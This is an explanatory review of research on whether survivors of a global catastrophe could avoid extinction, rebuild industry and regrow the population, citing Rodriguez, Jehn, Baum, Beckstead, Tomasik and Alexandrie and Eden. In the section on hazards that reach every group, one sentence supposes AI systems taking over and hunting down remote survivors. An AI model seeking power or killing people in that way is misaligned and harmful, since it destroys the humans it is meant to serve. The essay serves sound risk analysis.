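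In the 2021 interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris), Rodriguez gave much lower figures for how long supplies would last after a catastrophe that kills half of humanity: less than a week for all food and water together, or a week or two for grain. The difference could affect who starves in Case 1, but it hardly matters in Case 3. Two weeks of food for 4 billion people would feed 800,000 people for about 190 years, so spoilage would still limit how long the food lasted.

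Commenters found errors in both directions. One noted that food stocks just before the northern harvest are only about half their year-end level. Another pointed out that she had omitted farm animals, including about a billion cattle, as well as crops already in the ground.

Even if survivors have some time, they might not learn the skills they need fast enough. Rodriguez considers several parties of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition had more than 100 men and plenty of supplies, but they died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. She replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and expects more than 50 million people to have the skills and resources to carry on without any global infrastructure. She also searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the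 explorers, and found nearly all of it. But people who have read how to do something may still be unable to do it. One commenter also worried that scavenging would teach the wrong skills and reward local warlords who fight over what is left.

### Whether they would kill each other

Sociologists who study disasters mostly find that people cooperate afterwards, but Rodriguez doubts they would if nobody expected help to arrive. She thinks armed groups would hoard supplies and let others starve. She expects the violence to fade once the population has fallen to what the remaining resources can support, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. By the time of the interview, she put more weight on cooperation and pointed out that trains in the atom-bombed cities of Japan were running again within about two days, though those cities, unlike her survivors, had the rest of a country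 around them.

Several commenters thought this account assumed survivors would act too rationally. People who have lost almost everyone they know might fight for revenge. They might also fall into a security dilemma, in which each side arms or strikes first because it fears the other will. One commenter added that survivors might regain access to weapons of mass destruction before they restore laws, treaties or a stable balance of power.

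These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but they do not make extinction much more likely if the survivors are far apart. Rodriguez finds it hard to see how people who can barely feed themselves could kill small bands on several continents. She makes an exception for a world where only one region, such as part of Australia, is still habitable. One group there might use nuclear weapons without realising that the fallout would make the whole region unlivable.

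She acknowledges that some of this research is thin. She spent one or two hours on each of her discussions of violence and about an hour on natural disasters, and calls the whole analysis a first step.

### How many groups would have to fail

Rodriguez supports her conclusions with a simple calculation. If survivors live in n separate groups, and each group dies out with probability p regardless of what happens to the others, then all of them die out with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For the 800,000 survivors in Case 3, this gives:

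- 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out: about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction.
- 80 groups of 10,000, at 99% each: 45%. At 90% each, which is the highest figure Rodriguez finds believable, it falls to about 1 in 5,000.
- 8 groups of 100,000, at 80% each: just under 17%.

Scattering people looks very protective here only because the calculation treats the groups as independent. If there is also a 5% chance of something that kills every group at once, the chance of extinction becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × p<sup>n</sup>. With 800 groups, that is just over 5% instead of 1 in 3,000, and adding more groups barely reduces it. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated failures would make her results too optimistic. She mentions a colder climate that affects everyone, and the shock and distrust that all survivors might share.

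A commenter noticed that Rodriguez finds it implausible that large groups would have a 99% chance of dying out, yet expects the 4 billion survivors in Case 1 to shrink to between 10 and 100 million. If about 50 million remained, 98.75% would have died. The calculations for the first two cases so start with too many people, although this doesn't imply that the same share of groups would disappear, since many could shrink without vanishing. The commenter thought the risk was still fairly low using the Case 3 figures. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely a common cause of failure is, which the calculation cannot determine.

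### The smallest population that can last

Conservation biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting its **minimum viable population**. *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts* quotes a definition that requires an isolated population to have a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, despite natural catastrophes and bad luck in births, deaths, genes and environment. Rodriguez uses the term more loosely. Her figure of 100 to 1,000 people refers to the genetic diversity needed to repopulate the Earth, and she treats other dangers separately. A commenter traces the lower end to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who took 100 people as a reference point because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas.

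Estimates of the smallest workable crew for an interstellar voyage vary widely. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi in which a crew could reasonably survive if it started with more than 98 people. *World ships* (2020) compares their work with Smith's. Smith arrived at figures in the thousands because he expected that a catastrophe would eventually strike the ship and the crew would have nowhere to go. Small human populations on Earth have usually been able to move to new territory, and when one group died out, others carried on. Survivors of a collapse would keep these advantages unless only one region stayed habitable.

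Work on wild animals gives stricter thresholds. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes the "50/500 rule", under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. Some biologists want to double both numbers, while others think the original rule is sufficient. Effective size is a genetic measure that is usually much smaller than the number of animals alive. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* puts it at about a tenth of that number on average, so the long-term threshold is roughly 5,000 individuals, or 10,000 under the doubled rule. It also cites a median minimum viable population of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations.

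With a world population of 8.2 billion, a catastrophe that spares 0.01% leaves 820,000 people, about 80 times the strictest of these thresholds. One that spares 0.0001% leaves 8,200. They would meet every threshold except the doubled long-term rule if they all lived together, but if they were split into twenty isolated bands of 410, no band would reach even the 500 or so people that the short-term rule implies. Rodriguez places her tipping point, where extinction becomes more likely than not, between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors.

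How easily scattered bands could find each other therefore matters a great deal. Rodriguez calculates that if the survivors in Case 3 formed bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Her calculation ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to meet. Fear of infection might keep them apart, though she thinks it very unlikely that thousands of groups would avoid each other for a generation.

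Falling below a threshold does not make extinction certain. Rodriguez cites research suggesting that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. The Hainan gibbon population grew from seven or eight animals in the 1970s to 33 about 40 years later, but *The Genetic Status of the Critically Endangered Hainan Gibbon (Nomascus hainanus)* still describes its long-term survival as doubtful.

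### Did human ancestors ever come close to dying out?

A real case of humans surviving in tiny numbers would be better evidence than gibbons or simulations. In 2023, Hu and colleagues seemed to have found one. They used a new statistical method to estimate past population sizes from the genomes of 3,154 living people. According to the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, they concluded that a bottleneck, or sharp fall in population, left only about 1,280 breeding individuals to sustain the human lineage between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

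Other specialists were sceptical from the start. One told Lawler (2023) that almost all population geneticists found the claim unconvincing. According to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, the signal was clear in all 10 African populations but weak in the 40 others. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that the bottleneck is probably a statistical artefact. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (2025), found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Both models treat the ancestors of modern humans as a single mixing population, which may be wrong. Groocock (2025) describes a newer model in which all living people descend from two ancient groups that split apart and later merged.

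Scientists also once thought that the Toba supervolcano eruption 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humans, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes this unlikely.

Without these episodes, there is less reason to think either that humanity is fragile or that a thousand or so breeding adults could sustain it for over 100,000 years. Even a confirmed bottleneck would reveal little about the odds of survival, because a lineage that died out has no living descendants to sequence. Local extinctions may be a better guide. *The Middle Pleistocene (MIS 12) human dental remains* discusses a model in which early humans in Europe repeatedly died out or retreated during harsh glacial periods, while a source population farther east survived and later spread back. Rodriguez expects something similar after a collapse, with many groups failing and a few lasting.

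### Hazards that reach every group

Most familiar hazards would leave some survivors. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out in 80,000 Hours' *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* that a disease that kills 10% of the people it infects cannot kill more than 10% of humanity, even if everyone catches it. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction, and reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause extinction. Radioactive fallout is also patchy, and Rodriguez roughly estimates that a war with current arsenals might contaminate up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land at lethal levels.

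An asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, about ten kilometres across, is a more serious threat to scattered survivors. Ord thinks humanity might survive such an impact, but with a high risk of extinction. Such an impact is very unlikely, however. Even for asteroids more than one kilometre across, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact in the coming century.

Living far apart offers less protection against some engineered organisms. A pathogen with a long incubation period could infect most people before anyone knew to isolate. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They argued that such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A remote island community could then lose its crops as well as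 its people.

Weapons that seek out survivors would be worse still. One of Rodriguez's commenters thinks most of the extinction risk from war comes from possible future arsenals with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt people down even in bunkers. AI systems that took over and aimed to kill everyone could also reach people in remote places.

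### Refuges and food in a dark decade

Nuclear winter falls between these extremes, because it would cool the whole planet but not equally. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C and the Southern by 5–10°C. She expects farming to remain possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. In the interview, she and Wiblin add Tasmania, the Pacific islands and Chile, partly because people on a coast can fish. Tropical seas would not freeze, and Wiblin thinks plankton could still grow in quite dim light and feed fish. Survivors might also eat seaweed or grow mushrooms, which need no sunlight. The usual objection to such foods is that producing enough for billions of people would be very hard, but producing enough for a few thousand islanders would be much easier.

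David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people when ordinary farming fails. It has identified cold-tolerant crops that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter. But these crops are mostly planted far from the tropics, so people would have to move the seed long distances when long-distance trade might have stopped. Denkenberger also warns that migrants could overwhelm places such as Oceania, where farming would be easier. If most survivors ended up in one region, they would no longer form the independent groups that Rodriguez relies on. Denkenberger does not expect extinction even in fairly extreme catastrophes that block the sun, but he considers the chance of it too large to neglect.

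People who got through that first decade would still face ordinary natural hazards for as long as they remained few and poor. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of natural causes ending humanity in any given year is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the risk over 2,000 years is at most about 0.2%. Wiblin suggested a more cautious figure of perhaps a few per cent for the same period, and Rodriguez agreed. If either figure is roughly right, the descendants of 800,000 scattered survivors would probably last long enough to rebuild, even if it took many centuries.

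## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation

People can live for thousands of years without power stations, as most of human history shows. But the chance that civilisation recovers, r, is high only if the survivors' descendants are also likely to regain industry, meaning machines that run on fuel or electricity and the mines, factories and schools behind them. In "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but possible. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) are less confident in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They sketched rough probability curves, which they stress are tentative, and gave lost industry about an even chance of returning.

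This disagreement greatly affects the result of the loss formula. If q is 0.9 and nobody replaces humanity, lowering r from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the share of V lost from about 15% to 55%.

### Farming comes first

Industry needs a food surplus, so survivors who lost agriculture would have to regain it first. Baum and colleagues think survivors would very probably keep agriculture or regain it. The first generations would remember that farming can feed many people, and they would inherit crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. Some modern varieties do badly without industrial chemicals, but traditional ones would still yield far more than anything the first farmers had. But the soil would be salty or eroded in many places, and little easily mined phosphorus would be left for fertiliser. The soil would slowly improve, though crop varieties could die out if nobody planted them.

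If people stopped farming for many generations, whether they could start again might depend on the climate. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years. There were three warm periods between ice ages in that time, but humans developed agriculture only in the latest and most stable one. Baum and colleagues infer, very tentatively, that about one warm period in three is suitable for developing agriculture. Greenhouse gases could extend the current warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, but they could also bring deserts and disease, and the net effect on farming is unclear.

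Few catastrophes would test whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation. Even one that killed 99% of people everywhere would leave 10 to 20 million of today's subsistence farmers alive.

### Reasons to expect industry to return

Survivors would know that industry is possible, which no earlier society did. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, points out that inventions are often delayed because nobody has had the idea. Europeans, for example, could have built wheelbarrows long before they did. Many of the details would be available in books such as Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, which covers farming, materials, medicine, power and communications.

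In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik finds it implausible that survivors with so many written records would fail to relearn how industry works. He is less sure that they would have the resources or social organisation to rebuild it. He expects military rivalry to push them towards better technology. He also argues that China and Europe were both close to industrialising in the early 1800s despite fairly little contact.

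Metals would also be easier to find in some ways, because people have already refined them and gathered them in cities and landfills. Survivors could not use all the scrap right away, since even medieval European forges were not hot enough to melt iron. For energy, they could use wind and especially water power, which returns a lot of energy for the effort, at least with modern equipment. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, add that some machines could run on gas made from wood.

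In a passage Tomasik quotes, the economist Robin Hanson argues that resource depletion would matter little, because past growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. He argues that once survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Tomasik replies that some minimum of resources may still be essential, since no economy can grow without any.

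### Reasons to doubt it

Industrialisation has started independently only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Chinese, Greek, Indian and Roman societies had advanced scholarship and large trading networks but did not industrialise. Baum and colleagues describe two explanations for why Britain did. Robert Allen emphasises that Britain had expensive labour and cheap energy, which made it worth inventing machines. Joel Mokyr emphasises the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution. If both conditions had to hold at the same time, a second industrial revolution might take a very long time or never happen.

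Mokyr made a stronger claim to Nick Beckstead, who was then investigating global risks for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to Beckstead's summary in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), no other country would have developed antibiotics or computers without Europe's unusual scientific culture. David Christian, another historian Beckstead consulted, thought some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. The single historical case cannot settle the disagreement, because industry spread too fast for any other region to develop it independently.

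The most common worry is that survivors would have too little accessible coal. Britain's early factories relied on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of the world's easily reached coal is gone. One reader of Jehn's review argues that if industry grew only because people burned a finite fuel, a society without that fuel could never industrialise again. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks losing these fuels would matter less. In *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources, and at less than 90% if people use up the easily accessible fossil fuels before the catastrophe.

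Much of what skilled people know is also missing from books. Beckstead notes that scientists learn to do original research largely by working with other scientists, and that the best research happens in only a few places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or end the culture that supports it. Survivors might even reject industry because they blame it for the disaster.

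Many of the survivors' advantages would fade as metal rusted, paper rotted, and the last people who remembered factories died, but the shortage of coal would remain. Baum and colleagues therefore think industry is most likely to return soon after a collapse, if it returns at all.

### How long it took before

Jehn estimates recovery times from how long similar changes took in the past:

| Transition | Typical time | Main evidence |
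|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | about 2,000 years | archaeology of the Near East; how long ancient populations took to recover |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | about 2,500 years | 23 regional histories from the Seshat database |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | about 500 years | share of workers in farming since 1300 |

The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming and some form of government might need only the final 500 of those years. At the low rate of natural extinction given earlier, they would probably survive long enough in either case.

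Jehn offers these times as estimates for good conditions. They come from societies that completed each step, so they do not show how often societies complete a step at all. Modern humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before any of them farmed, so Jehn doubts that the first step would be easy to repeat. The second seems much more reliable, because people in China, Europe and the Americas took it independently. He is uncertain about the third.

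Societies have often recovered from smaller disasters. Jehn describes work by Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon data from 16 earlier studies to trace populations over 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more frequent declines recovered faster, which is worrying for modern civilisation because it has experienced almost none. Chinese and Egyptian states also collapsed and re-formed repeatedly. *The people's history of collapse* cautions that most written records of such events come from nobles and officials, who had the most to lose.

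All these recoveries happened while other regions were still functioning. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by adopting technology that other countries already had. After a global collapse, there would be no such countries. The past is therefore better evidence that people rebuild states and farms than that they would rebuild industry without outside help.

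Beckstead also points out that no one has seen what happens to a scientific and industrial society that loses half its members. The Black Death may have killed between 17% and 45% of the world's people, but it struck before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars came later, but none killed much more than 5%.

### A model of collapse and recovery

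*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years to estimate what share of that time each civilisation would be technologically active, partly because this affects whether distant observers could detect it.

The model tracks technology, T, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources, R. It follows a few rules:

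- In each active year, T grows by a fixed amount and R shrinks by a fixed amount.
- Civilisation collapses if R reaches zero, or if a random disaster strikes. Disasters have a fixed probability each year.
- At a collapse, T falls to a set share of its former level and R falls to zero.
- Nothing changes during the recovery delay, a set number of dormant years. R then returns to a set share of its original value, called the recovery fraction, and growth resumes.

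One scenario, "Living with the Land", has no random disasters, so its main results can be worked out by hand. Technology starts at 1 and grows by 0.006 a year, while resources start at 600 and shrink by 2.5 a year. Resources run out after 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 years, when technology has reached 1 + 240 × 0.006 = 2.44. The survivors keep a fifth of that technology, 0.49, and stay dormant for 100 years. Their recovery fraction is 0.10, so they restart with 60 units of resources, enough for 24 years. After that, 100 dormant years alternate with 24 active ones. In 1,000 years there are seven collapses and 384 active years, an active share of 0.38. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with slightly varied inputs, and the average active share for this scenario was also 0.38.

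| Scenario | Yearly resource loss | Recovery delay | Recovery fraction | Active share | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 2.5 | 100 years | 0.10 | 0.38 | 6.6 |
| Restoration | 1.5 | 60 years | 0.20 | 0.57 | 7.5 |
| Ouroboros | 1.3 | 70 years | 0.35 | 0.87 | about 2 |
| Golden Age | 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ten active shares range from 0.38 to 1.00. Seven scenarios collapse in every run. The two that never collapse, Golden Age and Out of Eden, use up no resources and face no random disasters, so the rules make collapse impossible.

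Blanco and colleagues then varied one input at a time. The recovery fraction and the rate of resource loss usually had the largest effects, and near certain thresholds a small change in either had a large effect. But in the Sword of Damocles scenario, where disasters strike about once every 200 years, the frequency of disasters matters most. In Living with the Land, doubling the recovery fraction or halving the delay raises the active share from 0.38 to 0.48, while halving resource loss raises it to 0.62.

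The inputs are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates from an earlier set of scenarios and chose the other values to fit each scenario's storyline. They acknowledge that the values linking types of government to collapse and recovery are not based on observation. The longest delay is 100 years, whereas Jehn's estimate for recovery starting from hunting and gathering is 50 times as long.

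More importantly for r, every civilisation in the model comes back after its delay, so the results cannot show how likely recovery is. The model also counts a civilisation as active whenever it has any resources left, even if it retains little technology. In Living with the Land, T drops to about 0.04 after the fourth collapse and climbs only to 0.18 before the fifth. The model counts all 24 years of that active period in full, although a society with less than a fifth of its starting technology has not recovered in the sense that matters here.

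### Recovery kits

Blanco and colleagues argue that people can improve the chances of recovery before a catastrophe. They suggest "recovery kits", stores of the knowledge survivors would need most, and count seed banks as a similar measure. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already holds more than a million seed samples. In their model, such stores raise the recovery fraction.

A kit is useful only if people find it and understand it. Survivors might recognise a bicycle without knowing how to ride it, or struggle to follow a manual if their language and schooling had changed. Blanco and colleagues also recommend research on sending messages to the distant future, which has so far mostly concerned warning signs for nuclear and toxic waste. One approach is to keep the memory alive through education, and another is to leave markers or objects that people could understand without that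 memory. Either could shorten the recovery delay.

The general case for kits is plausible, but the model supports it less than it seems to. Seeds fit the recovery fraction well, because that fraction represents resources being restored. Written knowledge would more naturally be represented as an increase in the share of technology that survives a collapse, but Blanco and colleagues found that this share has a negligible effect on their results. This is because technology in their model never affects resources, disasters or the length of the delay. Real survivors could use knowledge to gain resources, for example by building a water turbine for energy.

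### Fewer resources at each attempt

In the fruit-picking argument, mentioned earlier as a reason q might be less than 1, each civilisation picks all the apples it can reach, so the next needs longer ladders to get the same harvest. Scrap metal left by the first civilisation would help, but perhaps not for long. Much of it might corrode within about 500 years, and if recycling lost 5% of the metal every ten years, half would be gone in about 130 years.

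Scarcity would be dangerous because it slows progress. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides the future into stages, including a "time of perils" when people can destroy their own civilisation but have not yet settled other planets and stars. If the annual risk of collapse stays constant, the chance of surviving this stage is (1 − annual risk) raised to the power of the number of years it lasts.

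Suppose the dangerous period began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, so that today's civilisation has about 40 years left. A second civilisation would have to live through the whole period, and fewer resources could stretch it out. Dividing the second civilisation's chance of success by the present one's gives an estimate of q:

| Slowdown on the second attempt | Years at risk | q with 0.1% annual risk | q with 0.3% annual risk |
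|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.4 times | 170 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 4 times | 480 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 16 times | 1,920 | 0.15 | less than 0.01 |

In the bottom row, collapse is nearly as bad as extinction for V, even if recovery is certain. But nobody has measured the slowdown, and it might be close to zero. The calculation assumes the same annual risk however slowly a civilisation develops, but a poorer world might build fewer dangerous weapons. It leaves out third and later attempts, which would raise q slightly. It also defines success as spreading to the stars, a definition that people content with a long future on Earth need not accept.

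Baum and colleagues expect each successive civilisation to be smaller, mainly because fossil fuels would be depleted, but they are not confident. If accumulated knowledge, better crops and concentrated metals mattered more, each civilisation could be larger than the last.

### Whether a rebuilt world would have worse values

Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Beckstead and Tomasik both worry that these systems would be worse than today's.

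Beckstead points out that democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality made most of their progress in the last few centuries, and that nobody fully understands why. A catastrophe that hit open societies hardest could leave authoritarian ones in charge. A culture hostile to openness might then become permanent, even if its members later settled other planets. A more violent world with less capable or less careful scientists would also be more likely to make irreversible mistakes with powerful technology.

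Tomasik describes a severe catastrophe as a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. He considers the present unusually humane by historical standards, so the new conditions could easily be worse. He is particularly concerned that disasters would lead to wars, and that warring states would rush to build advanced AI without cooperating or making it safe.

One reply is that only fairly open societies can become technologically advanced, so any civilisation that rebuilt industry would end up with similar values. Tomasik cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that countries need inclusive institutions to keep growing once they reach the technological frontier. He thinks this could reduce the danger but not remove it, because conflict forces states to develop technology but not to become democratic. He gives present-day China as an example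 of an advanced country that is not a democracy.

Others reply that a catastrophe could even improve the future. Survivors might take later risks more seriously. Beckstead answers that people tend to learn narrow lessons, since experts often cite the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics but not for nuclear war. A setback might give society time to mature before it faced the most dangerous technologies, but Beckstead thinks it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives. Tomasik mentions research on the "resource curse", which links oil wealth to repression, so survivors with less oil might be freer. Researchers still dispute that link.

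A slow recovery could also make bad values less likely to become permanent. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the possibility that advanced AI would lock in the values the catastrophe produced. They note that losing industry would delay such AI considerably, so those values might fade before anyone could build it.

Beckstead accepts that modern civilisation has done harm, including to animals, but judges it clearly good on balance. Someone who gave more weight to factory farming might expect a rebuilt world to be an improvement and set q above 1. Tomasik, who cares most about reducing suffering, does not extend his argument to shelters and other recovery measures, because he thinks they would do little to prevent the chaos after a disaster and would help humans survive to spread suffering through space.

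### What losing industry would cost the future

Beckstead uses these worries to challenge the idea that people who care about the distant future should concentrate on preventing extinction. For most risks other than advanced AI, he thinks a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is far more likely than one that kills everyone. If the smaller catastrophe has even a modest chance of permanently damaging civilisation, the expected loss from it could be similar to the expected loss from extinction.

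Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate such damage by polling the audience at a presentation they gave at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. They asked how much of humanity's long-term potential would be lost if industry failed worldwide, and the average answer was 16%. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, supplied his own estimates for a second version of their model, and these averaged 7%.

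The 16% depends heavily on how Denkenberger and colleagues recorded the answers. Participants chose from four ranges, and they counted everyone who chose the highest, 10% to 100%, as answering 30%. Half of the participants chose that range, which accounts for 15 of the 16 percentage points. If that half meant 60% on average, the overall figure would be about 31%. Denkenberger and colleagues also cite a separate survey in which researchers on global catastrophic risk expected a food shortfall of only 10% to reduce humanity's potential by 13%. It is hard to believe that a 10% shortfall would do almost as much lasting damage as losing all industry.

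Sandberg also co-wrote the paper by Baum and colleagues. At least half of V would be lost if industry had only a 50% chance of returning, no successor replaced humanity, and q was no higher than 1. Sandberg's 7% is much lower, but it need not contradict that paper, because a worldwide power failure could leave factories, libraries and skilled workers in place.

For some risks, even losses of this size would be enough to support Beckstead's argument. Tomasik reproduces the median estimates from an informal 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, which gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of causing extinction. That leaves roughly a 9% chance of a war that kills over a billion people but not everyone. Such a war would have to destroy about 11% of V on average to match the expected loss from extinction. The conference audience's estimate of 16%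 is above that threshold, while Sandberg's 7% is below it. However, a war could kill a billion people without ending industry everywhere. For natural pandemics, the survey's estimates were 5% and 0.05%, which puts the threshold at about 1%.

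## Whether the population would return to its old path

Survivors could rebuild every factory, yet the population could remain much smaller than before. On the total view, that would be an enormous loss. With the values used earlier, the hypothetical disease that kills nine people in ten destroys 14% of V. If the population stayed at a tenth of its former size forever, q would drop from 0.90 to about 0.09 and the loss would rise to 91%, enough to count as an existential catastrophe even on Greaves's stricter threshold.

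When Parfit compares the two wars, he assumes that the population would grow back. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) dispute this assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a working paper that later became a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They accept the total view and the claim that most lives lie in the far future for the sake of argument.

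### The long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden start with policymakers who care only about people now alive and divide a fixed budget among several possible catastrophes. Spending on a risk lowers its probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Sensible policymakers keep moving money to wherever the next dollar saves the most present lives, until it saves equally many everywhere. For every catastrophe, it is then true that:

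**fall in probability per extra dollar × share of present lives at stake = λ**

Here λ (lambda) is a number that is the same for all the catastrophes.

Now suppose a philanthropist with a small sum to spend cares equally about every generation. The benefit of the philanthropist's next dollar is the same fall in probability, multiplied by the share of all present and future lives at stake. Substituting from the first equation gives:

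**benefit = λ × (share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost)**

The fraction in brackets is the **long-term value ratio**. Since λ is the same for every risk, risks differ only in this ratio, which reflects how long the damage lasts. A risk that was initially cheap to reduce has no advantage, because policymakers have already spent money on it until reducing it further was no cheaper than reducing the others.

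Extinction removes 100% of present lives and 100% of future ones, so its ratio is 1. If a catastrophe killed 40% of people but the population recovered enough that only 4% of all lives were lost, its ratio would be 0.1. If the population instead kept shrinking until 60% of all lives were lost, the ratio would be 1.5.

The ratio measures what another dollar of prevention achieves, not how bad a catastrophe is. A plague that killed 10% of people and left the population 10% smaller forever would have a ratio of 1, like extinction, but extinction would destroy ten times as much. The ratios match because the policymakers have already spent so much on preventing extinction that another dollar lowers its probability by only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on preventing the plague would lower the plague's.

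Severity equals the ratio multiplied by the share of people killed. When V is very large, severity is roughly the fraction of V lost. Since no catastrophe can remove more than the whole future, the ratio cannot exceed 2 for one that kills half of humanity, or about 1.01 for one that kills 99%.

### How many children survivors would have

If half the world's people vanished and nothing else changed, each farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines. Alexandrie and Eden expect wages and average wealth to rise, as seems to have happened in Europe after the Black Death, though historians disagree about how much workers gained. The long-run population then depends on how many children these richer survivors choose to have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models.

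#### Social norms

In the social determinants model, people aim for the family size that their culture considers ideal, and higher wages make no difference. If the world loses half its people, it stays half as populous as it would otherwise have been. The proportional loss persists in this way after a catastrophe of any size, so the ratio is always 1.

This model reverses Parfit's answer. The war that kills 99% of people also removes 99% of future lives, so the difference between peace and that war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, just as it is when only deaths count. Someone could give every future life full weight and still agree with the majority of the public that the first difference is greater.

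#### Limited resources

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the size of the population. A catastrophe leaves more land for each survivor, so the survivors can support more children, and births exceed deaths until the population reaches the limit again. Of the three models, only this one clearly supports Parfit's assumption.

A return to the old path can make the ratio very small. Suppose half of humanity dies, the population climbs steadily back to its old path over 500 years, and people then live on for a million years. The missing people amount to 125 years' worth of the full population, or about 0.0125% of the future. Dividing that by the 50% killed gives a ratio of 0.00025, so a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 4,000 times as much good.

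But if resources limit population, protecting them has permanent effects too. If the limit is farmland, permanently destroying 1% of it makes every later generation 1% smaller. Alexandrie and Eden therefore assign preventing such damage a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction. A war that ruined the soil could do more lasting harm than one that killed far more people but left the soil intact.

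#### Wages and time

Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed the model that economists most often use to study modern family size. Parents in the model value both their own consumption and their children. People can also replace natural resources with equipment, so population has no fixed ceiling.

Higher wages have two opposite effects on birth rates. They let people afford more children (the income effect), but they also increase the pay people lose by taking time off work to raise them, which discourages having children (the substitution effect). In Alexandrie and Eden's version, each child takes 16% of a parent's working time.

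Using standard values for most of the other inputs, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* finds that the income effect is stronger when a catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people. The population then partly recovers, and the ratio is below 1. Above about 13%, the substitution effect is stronger, and the population ends up proportionally smaller than the catastrophe left it. The ratio is highest when about 35% of people die. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title gives the peak as just under 2.4.

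With a ratio that high, a catastrophe that kills 35% of a world of 8.2 billion would leave about 5.3 billion people. Their descendants would then have so few children that the population would eventually settle at roughly 1.4 billion. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that ratios above 1 are possible, and they warn readers against drawing any stronger conclusion from the calculation. They also chose one of its inputs so that births would exactly replace deaths in the starting population.

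### When factories burn too

A pandemic kills people but leaves capital (buildings, machines and other produced equipment) intact, while a war can destroy both. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that the world has about $40,000 of capital per person, and they consider a nuclear war that destroys half the people and half the capital. The table compares that war with a pandemic that kills as many people. The wage figures follow from Alexandrie and Eden's assumption that a third of income goes to capital, so doubling capital per worker multiplies wages by 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.26.

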